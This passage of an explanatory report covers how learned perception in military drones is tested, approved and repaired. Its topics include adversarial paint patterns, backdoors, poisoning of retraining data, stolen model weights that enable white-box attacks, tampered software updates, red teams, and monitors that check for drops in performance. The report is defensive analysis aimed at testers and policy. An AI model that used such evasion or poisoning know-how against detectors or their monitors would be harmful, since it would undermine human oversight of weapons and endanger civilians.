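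The method works for controllers that choose from a short list of actions. When Krish and colleagues applied the errors from the formation test to a version with continuous controls, the aircraft came close to each other but did not collide. Engineers still can't verify a whole vehicle this way. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) reports that complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts is not yet feasible, so it recommends monitoring them during operation.

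### Slowing, returning, loitering or asking

A vehicle that distrusts its perception needs something else to do, and each common fallback can fail in combat:

| Fallback | When communications and satellite navigation are jammed | When stopping or staying is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down or stop | Still works | Leaves the vehicle exposed for longer, and fixed-wing aircraft can't stop |
| Return to base | Needs navigation without satellites | Leaves the area, but may reveal the base |
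| Loiter and look again | Works if the vehicle can hold its position | Uses up battery within the enemy's range |
| Ask an operator | Fails if the link is down | Adds a delay while the vehicle waits |

Slowing down gives the detector more frames and shortens the braking distance. The extra frames help when noise causes the errors, but a stable adversarial pattern may fool the detector in those frames too. Slowing down also leaves the vehicle exposed for longer. If a supply robot has a 1% chance of being hit in each minute on open ground, a 2-kilometre crossing carries a risk of about 11% at 10 km/h and about 21% at 5 km/h.

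A drone returning without satellite signals can rely on inertial sensors for a short distance, but after ten minutes the error in the earlier example would put it almost two kilometres off course. It can correct this error by comparing the ground below with stored images, although snow or destruction may make the ground hard to recognise. An attacker who wanted to protect a truck from the drone has succeeded even if the drone returns safely.

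Loitering is the most useful response to a suspected adversarial pattern because it changes the drone's viewing angle. In the earlier example, where the pattern fails within a narrow wedge of viewing angles, a circling drone gets a clear view about every 63 seconds, and each view lasts long enough for its tracker to confirm the truck. But the truck can drive away in the meantime, and a small drone is an easier target when it circles for several minutes.

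The right choice therefore depends on the vehicle and where it is operating. A mine-hunting submersible can usually stop or make another pass safely. For a strike drone within seconds of a possible target, the safest default is probably to break off the attack. The drone may lose its target, but it is less likely to hit the wrong one.

### What an operator adds

Tricks aimed at machines, such as painted stripes or misleading signs, rarely fool people, so an operator can catch errors that a second neural detector may share with the first. An operator helps less against tricks that also fool people, such as a realistic decoy or a vehicle hidden under netting.

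An operator who reviews only the software's detections, as in the search Zhang and colleagues imagined, can remove false alarms but never sees a truck the software missed. To find those trucks, people also have to review footage in which the software detected nothing.

Both tasks become harder when one person supervises many vehicles. If each vehicle sends one alert a minute and each review takes ten seconds, six vehicles take up all of the operator's time, and with twelve, half the alerts get no review. Because alerts arrive irregularly, delays begin with fewer than six vehicles. By a standard queueing formula, an alert waits an average of 10 seconds with three vehicles and 50 seconds with five, which is twice the 25 seconds a strike drone takes to cover its last 500 metres.

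An opponent can add to this workload with cheap decoys. Zhang and colleagues expect decoys to occupy reviewers so much that they may have to ignore the software. If decoys double the number of alerts, three vehicles are enough to fill the operator's time. The operator also becomes less likely to notice trucks that the software misses. A person who divides their attention equally among ten video feeds watches each for only six seconds a minute, so they may not see a truck that is visible for five seconds.

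Jamming cuts the vehicle off from its operator. The vehicle can prepare by requesting approval before the link fails, for example when it first detects a truck from far away. The tracker then has to keep following the same truck without the link, and the operator can't correct it if an adversarial pattern fools it at close range.

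## Testing, approval and repair in service

Testers have to judge how often a vehicle will fail before it enters service, and they can afford only a limited number of test runs. If a drone fails each flight with probability p and the flights are independent, the chance that n flights in a row succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 299, this is just under 5%. This is why about 300 successful flights in a row support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence: a worse drone would get through such a test less than one time in twenty. In general, n flights without a failure support the claim

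p < 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If one flight fails, the testers need 473 flights in total to support the same claim, and if two fail, they need 628. To show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, they need 2,995 flights without any failure.

Flights on the same day share the same light, weather and truck, so their results aren't fully independent. A common correction divides the number of flights by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of flights per day and ρ is the correlation between results on the same day. For 300 flights spread over ten days with ρ = 0.2, the divisor is 6.8. The test then gives about as much information as 44 independent flights, and the upper limit rises from 1% to between 6% and 7%. If the day's conditions completely determined the results, there would be only ten independent observations and the limit would be 26%.

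The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose all 300 flights succeed independently, with the same mix of conditions as in the earlier example of a drone's mission record:

| Condition | Flights | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 270 | 1.1% |
| Snow | 27 | 10.5% |
| Truck with an adversarial pattern | 3 | 63% |
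| All conditions in this mix | 300 | 1.0% |

An opponent who paints every truck moves all the missions into the row with three flights.

If one pattern in a hundred defeats the detector, an opponent who tries 299 patterns has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, while a tester who tries 20 has only an 18% chance. The opponent also needs to know which pattern worked, which is hard to tell in the field but easy with a captured drone.

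### Noise tests, simulated attacks and red teams

The statistics above apply directly to noise tests, because these sample ordinary conditions. Attack tests search for the worst case instead. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed search doesn't put an upper limit on failures under attack, because a better attacker might have succeeded.

| Test | What it can establish | What it can miss |
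|---|---|---|
| Noise and weather | The failure rate in the conditions sampled | Patterns that an opponent designs |
| Simulated attack | Weaknesses across thousands of patterns and views | Printing, distance, vibration and other physical effects |
| Field red team (people who play the enemy) | Whether a trick works on the actual vehicle | Patterns the team didn't think of, and rare failures |
| Adaptive attack | Whether a defence survives an attacker who knows it | Cheaper tricks, and attacks stronger than the tester's |

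Simulated attacks can overstate or understate a vehicle's vulnerability. In RAND's Jeep flights, patterns that had nearly eliminated detections when added digitally reduced them much less once printed. A digital test of paint patterns can also miss vulnerabilities because it leaves out other attacks, such as propping a plastic sheet against a propane tank.

It makes sense to use the tests in sequence. Four distances, eight viewing directions, three levels of light, four kinds of weather and five patterns give 1,920 combinations, and flying each one 299 times would take about 574,000 flights. A simulator can run all the combinations, and a field team can then fly the 20 or 30 that did worst in simulation, along with some chosen at random. The random ones show how inaccurate the simulation is across all the combinations. They are needed because a simulator that models haze badly may rank the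 wrong combinations as worst.

These tests have to use the model that will run on the vehicle. Zhang and colleagues warned that their attack success rates came from a simple network and small photographs, and recommended that the Pentagon measure these rates on its production models.

A test report that gives only the share of frames in which an attack worked leaves out most of what a commander needs. For example, the sticker attacks on stop signs looked far more dangerous when measured per frame than over a whole approach to the sign. A useful report would cover at least the points below. The figures are invented.

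| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Attack budget | One roof pattern of up to 2 by 2 metres; the designers had the model's weights; they tried 40 patterns |
| Conditions varied | 50 to 300 metres, all directions, 12 days, three of them rainy and two snowy |
| Correlation over time | Length of each run of missed frames, and results listed separately for each day |
| Mission outcome | The drone lost the truck in 31 of 240 flights with the pattern and 6 of 240 with plain paint |

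The flights with plain paint are essential because the drone would have lost some trucks anyway. The team should also report how many patterns it tried, because readers can't tell from the best result alone whether the weakness took an hour or a month to find. The report also has to name the model version, since retraining changes the decision boundary and the old results may no longer hold.

### What the National Academies recommended

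The US Air Force asked the National Academies to examine how it tests systems that use AI. The National Academies committee concluded in its 2023 study that existing tests can reveal many attacks they were not designed to detect, if the attack pushes performance below the required level during a test. Developers can check a model on data kept out of its training, and trials under operational conditions can reveal the effects of weather and terrain.

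This approach can't find a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the test. The National Academies therefore recommended testing the monitor instead. Testers plant their own backdoor, trigger it, and check whether the software that monitors the model during operation detects the drop in performance. This is a sensible way to test a monitor without knowing the enemy's trigger. It works less well for a pattern that hides a truck, because a monitor can't easily detect the drop in performance without other evidence that the truck is there.

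The committee also wanted red teams and testers to work closely. The red team looks for new attacks, the engineers train against them, and the testers add them to the regular trials. The committee expected attacks on AI to develop as attacks on computer networks did in the early 2000s, with a rush of individual attacks followed by common defences and policies. If that's right, a fixed list of attacks will go out of date quickly, and a vehicle that passed in 2023 won't have been tested against the new attacks of 2026.

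### Official requirements in late 2026

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its last full revision took effect on 25 January 2023 and covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions. It requires realistic testing against adaptive adversaries who use practicable countermeasures. The Pentagon's operational test office must judge, for the systems it oversees, whether the tests give "sufficient confidence" that failures are as rare and harmless as possible. That wording sets no percentage, so officials might disagree about whether 30 test flights are enough or 3,000 are needed.

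The word "practicable" does not settle whether tests must include adversarial patterns. An official who accepts RAND's argument that such patterns are rarely a practical way to hide could leave them out of a test and still comply, while one who has read about the umbrella attacks on small drones might insist on including them.

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains. Many weapons that could select targets without an operator fall into this category because of how armed forces use them. But if an adversarial pattern makes a drone's tracker jump from the selected truck to the bus behind it, the drone attacks something that nobody selected. Whether such a weapon stays semi-autonomous therefore depends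 partly on how its tracker performs under attack.

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued in June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. In July, Just Security described the update as pending. The deadline fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, and it isn't clear from public reporting whether the Pentagon met it.

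The memorandum calls for both reliability, defined as performing as required "without failure, under given conditions", and robustness, defined as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A drone that fails only against painted trucks can count as reliable if the given conditions don't include painted trucks, but it isn't robust. The memorandum also gave the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI, and called for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. Standard methods would make results easier to compare, but they could also encourage developers to prepare only for the standard attacks.

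Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It applies to military AI in general, not only to weapons, and builds on an earlier principle that AI-enabled systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. It makes named senior officers responsible for ensuring that projects follow the policy. NATO's 2021 principles call for testing within well-defined uses throughout a system's life, which suits the statistics because a failure rate has meaning only for a stated use. Neither text specifies how many test flights to run or which attacks to test, so the people who approve each vehicle have to decide.

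### Who does the testing

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office to 46, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. The office assesses weapons independently of the people who buy and promote them. Following the National Academies' recommendations would add to that work, because it requires running red teams, planting test backdoors and repeating trials after retraining.

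Hegseth has since started to reorganise how the armed forces buy and use drones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a team called Project Agincourt is to have the Autonomous Warfare Command partly working by 1 October 2027. Until then, a joint task force handles operational testing, training and deployment, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own authority over operational tests. The bill's prospects are uncertain, as the title of Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* indicates.

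It makes sense to let the same people test and deploy a drone, because they know how they will use it and can report a fault to the manufacturer the same day. But they are also under pressure to field it, and if the drone misses a hidden truck that nobody looks for, nobody will report the fault.

The project's leaders wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is more realistic than any test range because the enemy is trying to survive, but it measures performance against an enemy who may not have adapted yet. Competitions tend to be short, and a drone that wins one with 20 flights and no failures could still have a failure rate of up to 14%. A drone model could do well in a competition and in its first month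 of combat, then fail once the enemy has recovered a few copies.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, including software that identifies targets. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that teaches those principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. The survey also didn't measure how well any of them withstand attack.

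### GARD and SABER

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded two programmes on this problem. One, GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), began around 2020 and aimed to develop defences against broad classes of attack instead of single attacks. Its most lasting products are probably its public tools. Armory runs the same attacks against different defences under the same settings, so researchers can reproduce each other's results. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM started, is a library of attacks and defences.

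GARD's researchers also used APRICOT, a collection from the research organisation MITRE of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places, taken from different distances and angles and in different light. It was hard to keep the patches effective in uncontrolled settings, but some still made detectors report the object the attacker had chosen, occasionally even detectors that the patches hadn't been designed for. Patches also transferred between detectors in the tests on cars and drones, but rarely. The photographs mostly show streets and parks from a person's height, so good results on them are weak evidence of how a detector would perform on an aircraft.

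SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), which DARPA announced in 2025, is closer to what the National Academies recommended. It is meant to build a model red team that attacks autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in operational exercises. The team can combine physical patterns with electronic warfare and cyberattacks, as a real opponent would. For example, a jammer might cut off the operator just before a pattern makes the tracker lose the truck, a combination that testers would miss if they tested the jammer and the pattern separately.

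Success rates from such exercises would fill the largest gap in the evidence, since almost every published attack targets a research model or a commercial product. An armed force has good reason to classify these rates, so outsiders may learn that an exercise took place but not whether the vehicle passed.

### Noticing an attack and repairing the model

A vehicle that fails against a new pattern can become dependable again if somebody repairs it quickly enough. Zhang and colleagues compare this to the contest between radar and jamming in the Second World War, in which both sides' equipment failed repeatedly. The advantage went to the side that was quicker to recognise a defeated device, withdraw it and issue a new one. They divide the repair of an AI system in a similar way:

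| Step | RAND's estimate | What can slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the attack | Highly variable; depends on luck, spot checks or statistical alerts | A missed truck leaves no trace in the drone's log |
| Developing a countermeasure | Days to weeks | Too few pictures of the new pattern |
| Installing new software | Hours | Drones that someone has to connect by cable, one at a time |
| Training personnel | Weeks | New tactics, or crews who no longer trust the software |

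Spot checks can speed up the first step. Suppose a detector normally finds 80% of trucks, and a new paint pattern lowers this to 40%. An analyst searches old footage by eye for ten trucks with the pattern, then checks how many the software detected. If five or fewer detections trigger an alarm, this check catches the problem 83% of the time, with a 3% risk of a false alarm.

If the analyst comes across two trucks a day, finding ten painted ones takes five days when the opponent has painted every truck and about 50 days when only one in ten carries the pattern. A rare pattern protects fewer trucks but stays effective for longer, so an opponent with a good pattern might save it for the most valuable vehicles. Finding the pattern also depends on someone checking for it, and in the Government Accountability Office's survey, three of the ten officials didn't know whether their project would have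 continuous monitoring after deployment.

RAND's estimates don't list a separate step for testing the repaired model, but the directive calls for new tests after software changes. A team that flies 25 times a day needs 12 days for 300 flights. Part of this testing can be automated. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* describes a September 2026 Pentagon policy that connects operational evaluation to automated systems for building and delivering software. Such a system could run a retrained detector on thousands of hours of old footage overnight and flag any type of truck the detector now misses. It can't show how the drone would have flown in response, because recorded footage doesn't change with the drone's movements.

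Suppose it takes 20 days to notice an attack, 10 to develop a fix, 12 to test it and one to install it. If the opponent changes the pattern every 60 days, the drones face a pattern they can't handle 72% of the time. Cutting installation from a day to an hour lowers this only to 70%, but halving the time to notice the attack lowers it to 55%. If the opponent changes the pattern every 30 days, each fix arrives after the opponent has stopped using the pattern it was made for. Each fix still has some value, because the opponent can't safely reuse an old pattern as long as the network can still handle it.

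Accounts from Ukraine are consistent with this cycle but don't confirm its speed. Russia's striped trucks were easy to notice, since photographs circulated within days and anyone can see the stripes. An optimised pattern that resembled ordinary camouflage might go unnoticed for much longer. Collecting new pictures seems to be the slow part, judging by Maven's retraining and what Humphreys told RFE/RL about the striped trucks, though engineers could digitally repaint trucks in existing footage.

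None of these accounts gives both the date a pattern appeared and the date a retrained model recognised it, so they don't show whether repair takes hours or months. They do suggest an easy precaution, which is to run every new photograph of an enemy vehicle through the army's current detector on the day it appears. This would at least reveal whether the paint defeats the detector before many drones have missed their targets.

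Repairing a detector by retraining it also gives the opponent another chance to attack. The National Academies point out that an attacker can manipulate the data used for retraining as well as the original training data. Pictures from the front show what the enemy has chosen to display. If Russian crews put the same small marking on civilian vans and a few military trucks, a hurried retraining might teach the detector to associate the marking with targets or to ignore trucks that carry it, depending on how people labelled the pictures. Having a second person check the labels and testing the detector on older pictures would reduce this risk but take some time.

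### Is ordinary hacking the likelier route?

The National Academies rank attackers gaining access through ordinary software weaknesses as the most likely risk to AI systems, and call strong cyber defence the first line of protection. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that an intruder inside a network could do worse than change pixels. A single intrusion can affect every vehicle that receives the same update, whereas a pattern painted on a truck protects only that truck.

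Both judgements are reasonable, but they rest on expert opinion about what attackers can do, not on counts of how often each kind of attack has succeeded against military vehicles. They also apply better to some vehicles than to others. A large surveillance aircraft depends on data links, ground stations and software from many suppliers, and an intruder can try to enter any of them. An intruder can't get into a cheap strike drone with no radio link during flight, although someone could still tamper with its software at the factory or the depot. An attacker can use paint against both kinds of vehicle without access to either.

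Attackers can also combine hacking with adversarial patterns. An intruder who copies a model's weights once, without changing anything, makes white-box attacks possible. Even after the defenders close the security hole, the resulting patterns keep working until the model is retrained. Encrypting the weights on each drone and replacing a model after a suspected theft would therefore also protect against painted patterns, so cyber defence deserves much of the budget even if patterns turn out to be the greater threat.

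Fast repair makes the security of the update system more important. If an army can send a new model to thousands of drones within hours, an intruder who controls the update system can send a tampered one just as quickly. The Pentagon's new software policy requires its departments to protect these delivery systems as critical infrastructure and to list the outside components in their software. A drone can also check an update's digital signature before accepting it. This blocks files altered in transit, but it doesn't help if an attacker altered the training images before engineers built and signed the model.
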